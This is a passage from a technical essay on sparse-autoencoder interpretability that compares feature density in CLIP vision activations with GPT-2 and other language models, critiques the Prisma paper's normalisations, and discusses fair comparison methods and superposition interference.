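*Prisma* offers four possible explanations for the gap. One is that images contain denser information than text. Word frequencies follow a power law, with a few very common words and a long tail of rare ones, and visual features may lack this pattern. Patches near the centre of an image, where photographers tend to put the subject, have a higher L0. This is consistent with fuller patches needing more atoms, but it doesn't show that a typical patch contains ten times as much information as a word.

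Another explanation is the size of the patches. CLIP ViT-B/32 turns an image into about 50 tokens, while GPT-2 accepts up to 1,024, about 20 times as many. Dividing 500 atoms by 20 gives 25, which is within GPT-2's range. The division is correct, but 25 is not the number of atoms per patch, as the paper labels it. Written out, the calculation is

$$\frac{50 \times 500}{1{,}024} \approx 24$$

It adds up the active atoms in a whole image and divides the total by 1,024, treating one image as equivalent to 1,024 tokens of text. That number is only the longest input GPT-2 can take, which doesn't make it a fair equivalent for an image. In Bloom's *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, the configuration for the first of these SAEs has a context of 128 tokens. Dividing by 128 instead gives 195, still several times the figure for GPT-2.

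The correction also does not affect interference, which arises between features in the same activation vector. If a patch has 500 active features, they all share the same 768 dimensions, however many other patches the image has.

Patch size could still matter, and training SAEs on otherwise similar models with different patch sizes would be an easy way to test this. If each image has a fixed amount of content split among its tokens, going from the 49 patches of CLIP ViT-B/32 to the 256 patches of DINOv2 should reduce L0 from 500 to about 96. Fel and colleagues' DINOv2 dictionary used an L0 of 8, so patch size alone would not explain the difference between those two models.

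The third explanation, that CLS and patch tokens serve different functions, is well supported as a description of CLIP but does not explain why representing patches takes more atoms than representing words. In SAEs trained only on CLS tokens, fewer than 5 percent of the atoms were ever active in the first four layers, while nearly all were active in the last two, so the token's content becomes more varied with depth. The paper also uses this explanation to lower the Kandinsky figure. It divides 122,631 by 256 patches to get 479, then divides by 4, to match GPT-2's 1,024 tokens, to get 120. The correction makes even less sense here, because all the active atoms describe one vector.

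The last explanation is that SAE training methods developed for language work poorly on images. The same paper's tables contain considerable evidence for something like this.

### How much of the gap comes from the SAE

For the CLS token, Joseph and colleagues trained both ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty and top-k SAEs with 64 active atoms. After the first layer, the ReLU SAE explained 82 percent of the variance with 935 atoms, while the top-k SAE explained 90 percent with 64. In the last layer, the ReLU SAE explained 65 percent with 386 atoms, and the top-k SAE explained 84 percent with 64. In every layer, the top-k SAE explained more variance than the ReLU SAE or at most about one percentage point less. Most of the atoms the ReLU SAEs used were unnecessary for that level of accuracy.

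The penalty also varied between layers. For SAEs trained only on patch tokens, its weight was between $10^{-12}$ and $3 \times 10^{-7}$ in 11 of the 12 layers. Those SAEs explained 99 percent of the variance with 758 to 1,008 atoms, about as many as the vector has dimensions. In the remaining layer, the weight was $10^{-4}$, and the SAE explained 72 percent with 89 atoms. Differences in L0 across these layers therefore mostly reflect the penalty.

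CLIP SAEs still use far more atoms per token than GPT-2 SAEs when the two reconstruct equally well. At 91 percent of variance explained, a GPT-2 SAE uses about 54 atoms per token and a CLIP SAE uses 718. At 98 percent, the figures are roughly 15 to 19 for GPT-2 and 1,500 to 2,000 for CLIP.

The CLIP SAEs had much less training, which could account for part of this. According to the model card *GPT2 Small SAEs*, the GPT-2 dictionaries have about 25,000 atoms each and were trained on 300 million tokens, or 12,000 per atom. The CLIP dictionaries have 49,152 atoms and were trained on one pass through ImageNet, which is about 64 million tokens (1.28 million images at 50 tokens each), or 1,300 per atom. An SAE that has not yet learned the right directions may need to use many poorly fitting atoms instead.

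Top-k SAEs allow a somewhat better comparison because they fix the number of active atoms. *SmolLM2-135M Layer-Complete Top-K SAE Suite*, another model card, describes SAEs for a small language model whose residual stream has 576 dimensions. The table lists them with the other dictionaries, and all ranges are across layers.

| Activations | Type of SAE | Active atoms per token | Explained variance (%) |
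|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | ReLU | 12–71 | 91–99 |
| SmolLM2 | top-k | about 46 on average | 87–99 |
| CLIP, all tokens | ReLU | 718–2,068 | 91–99 |
| CLIP, all tokens | top-k | 64 | 68–83 |
| CLIP, CLS token only | top-k | 64 | 84–96 |
| DINOv2, all tokens | BatchTopK | 8 on average | more than 88 |

With a similar number of active atoms, the SAEs explain less of CLIP's activations than of SmolLM2's. This is better evidence of a real difference than the L0 figures alone, although the SmolLM2 SAEs also had far more training, about 3 billion tokens. The figures in the CLS row are close to those for the language models, so most of the CLIP gap is in the patch tokens.

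DINOv2 is the main reason not to generalize from CLIP to other vision models. Its tokens also have 768 dimensions and its dictionary is smaller than CLIP's, yet 8 atoms explain more of its activations than 64 do for CLIP. Requiring its atoms to be averages of real activation vectors may have helped, as may its smaller patches and different training objective. CLIP is trained to match whole images with captions, which doesn't directly train its patch tokens to be well-structured, while DINOv2's objective includes the patches. On this measure, CLIP differs more from DINOv2 than from the language model SmolLM2.

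### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison would report how much an SAE recovers at several values of L0, since a single value mostly reflects the researcher's settings. It would use SAEs of the same type, with the same number of atoms per dimension and training vectors per atom. Counting only atoms that noticeably affect the reconstruction would keep thousands of tiny strengths from inflating L0.

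Explained variance is also a poor measure for comparing models. If a few directions account for most of the variation in one model's activations, a few atoms will explain most of the variance, even if the model uses many weaker directions. A control with random vectors of the same covariance, like the one in Li's comparison of seeds, would show how much of the explained variance comes from this. Researchers could also replace each model's activations with the reconstruction and measure the damage to its output, as a share of the damage from replacing them with their average.

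The models compared should be as similar as possible. CLIP's image and text encoders learned from the same image-caption pairs, so comparing them would remove most of the difference in training data and objective. Multimodal language models offer an even closer match because image and text tokens pass through the same layers. A researcher could train one SAE on both kinds of token and compare them at equal reconstruction quality, or train separate SAEs to check that one modality doesn't dominate the shared dictionary.

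Existing work on multimodal models has mostly not measured whether an image token has more active features than a text token. The two results here show only that the modalities can share directions. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports exploratory experiments on multimodal language models and finds evidence of representations shared between vision and language. In Claude 3 Sonnet, some atoms of an SAE trained only on text also responded to images of the same concepts.

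Researchers can also measure density without an SAE. Tigges and colleagues kept only the most active 7.8 percent of neurons in the parts of a Qwen model that handled each token, 320 out of 4,096 per layer, and set the others to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9 percent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) then measured how many neurons each of 23 language models needed to keep the rise in loss within 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

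The same procedure would work on the MLP layers of a vision transformer, given a suitable measure of loss. It would not require choosing a dictionary, but it would measure how many neurons matter, not how many features are present. The Gemma results also show that language models have no single density to compare vision models with, because density by this measure depends strongly on model size. GPT-2 small is smaller than any of the 23 models.

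### Continuous features and word-like ones

Text is made of discrete tokens from a fixed vocabulary. *Prisma* points out that image patches have no such vocabulary and vary continuously. This difference is greatest at the input. The first SAE in Bloom's GPT-2 set reconstructs the vectors entering the first layer, which depend only on the token and its position. Its dictionary has 24,576 atoms and GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so many common tokens could each have their own atom. An SAE for image patches has no comparable set of inputs to memorize, because two patches are almost never identical.

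Continuous features can raise L0 even when the number of features stays the same. An atom for a word is either on or off, but a curve whose orientation falls between two tiles activates the atoms for both. Features with more dimensions may need more atoms, since if small atoms cover a region of $d$ dimensions, as triangles cover a plane, describing a point takes up to $d + 1$ of them. The blocks that Fel and colleagues trained on DINOv3 used two to four dimensions on average, which would mean three to five atoms per feature. That increase is substantial but smaller than the 6- to 35-fold gap between the ranges for CLIP and GPT-2.

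A patch can also have many properties at once, including colour, texture, brightness and position in the image. It may contain an edge between two objects, each with its own category. Some properties, such as lighting, are always present to some degree, so the case for giving them their own dimensions in a network is the same as for the always-active position atoms in DINOv2.

Vision and language models differ in degree. Language models also have features that vary continuously, and much of Bhalla and colleagues' evidence for curved features came from language models. Vision models also have word-like features, such as CLIP's units for particular people. A layer's depth may matter as much as the model's modality, because a language model starts with discrete tokens and has to infer graded properties such as tone, while a vision model starts with graded pixels and may end with discrete categories.

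What a model has to output also affects how tightly it packs features. GPT-2 scores about 50,000 possible next tokens using a vector of 768 numbers, so the tokens' directions must overlap. InceptionV1 has 1,024 units in its last layer and only 1,000 ImageNet classes to distinguish, so each class can have a separate direction. This may be one reason the last layer can be so easy to interpret in Cammarata's retrained versions. DINOv2 has over 100,000 learned prototypes, which makes it closer to GPT-2 in this respect. The difference therefore depends on the training objective as much as on whether the model handles images or text.

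### What dense codes would mean for interference

If the active atoms in CLIP's dense codes were all separate features of similar strength, interference would be severe. Suppose $k$ features are active at strength 1 along random directions in $m$ dimensions. Each adds an error of about $1/\sqrt{m}$ to the readout of any other feature. The errors have random signs and partly cancel, so their typical total is

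$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{m}}$$

The last column of the table gives the estimated number of inactive atoms, in a dictionary of 49,152, that would appear active at more than half strength.

| Active features in 768 dimensions | Typical interference | False readings above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.10 | almost none |
| 20 | 0.16 | about 50 |
| 50 | 0.26 | about 1,200 |
| 500 | 0.81 | about 13,000 |

With 500 active features, the false signal is nearly as strong as the true one. Better decoders than a dot product can remove some of the error, but they can't always identify the active atoms, because different sets can produce the same vector, as two curves could on the ring of eight atoms. This ambiguity appears in any number of dimensions. If a dictionary in $m$ dimensions has many more than $m$ atoms, no decoder can recover every possible combination of more than $m/2$ active atoms, or 384 for 768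 dimensions.

Many of CLIP's codes exceed this limit, so their atoms cannot all be separate features that occur in any combination and that the network can always tell apart. More plausibly, many of the active atoms are weak, describe parts of the same continuous feature, or correct the errors of other atoms. In that case, an L0 of 500 overstates the number of features in a patch. If a better SAE confirmed that patches contain hundreds of independent features, those features would nearly fill the available dimensions and leave little room for superposition in those tokens.

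Individual atoms are still rarely active in either model. An average CLIP atom is active on about 1 percent of patches when L0 is 500, and an average GPT-2 atom is active on 0.2 percent of tokens when L0 is 50. Both rates are far below the probability of one half at which sharing stopped being worthwhile in the two-feature example. But only one other feature could interfere in that example, whereas in a real layer the errors from all the active features add up.

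Rare features can also overlap harmlessly if they never occur together. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) discusses connections between features that exist only because the features pass through the same small residual stream. Anthropic researchers had found that many connections between features in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens because the two features were never active together. Denser codes would make such harmless connections less common. If atoms were active independently, two given atoms would both be active on about 1 in 10,000 CLIP patches and 1 in 240,000 GPT-2 tokens.

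Turner and colleagues score the connections in a one-layer language model by how much they affect its output and whether they help or harm it. A similar analysis of CLIP's patch tokens could test whether they are as dense as their SAEs suggest. If the active atoms are mostly separate features, it should find frequent harmful interference, or other weights that cancel it. If they are mostly tiles and corrections, removing the weak atoms and refitting the rest should shorten the code considerably with little effect on CLIP's output.
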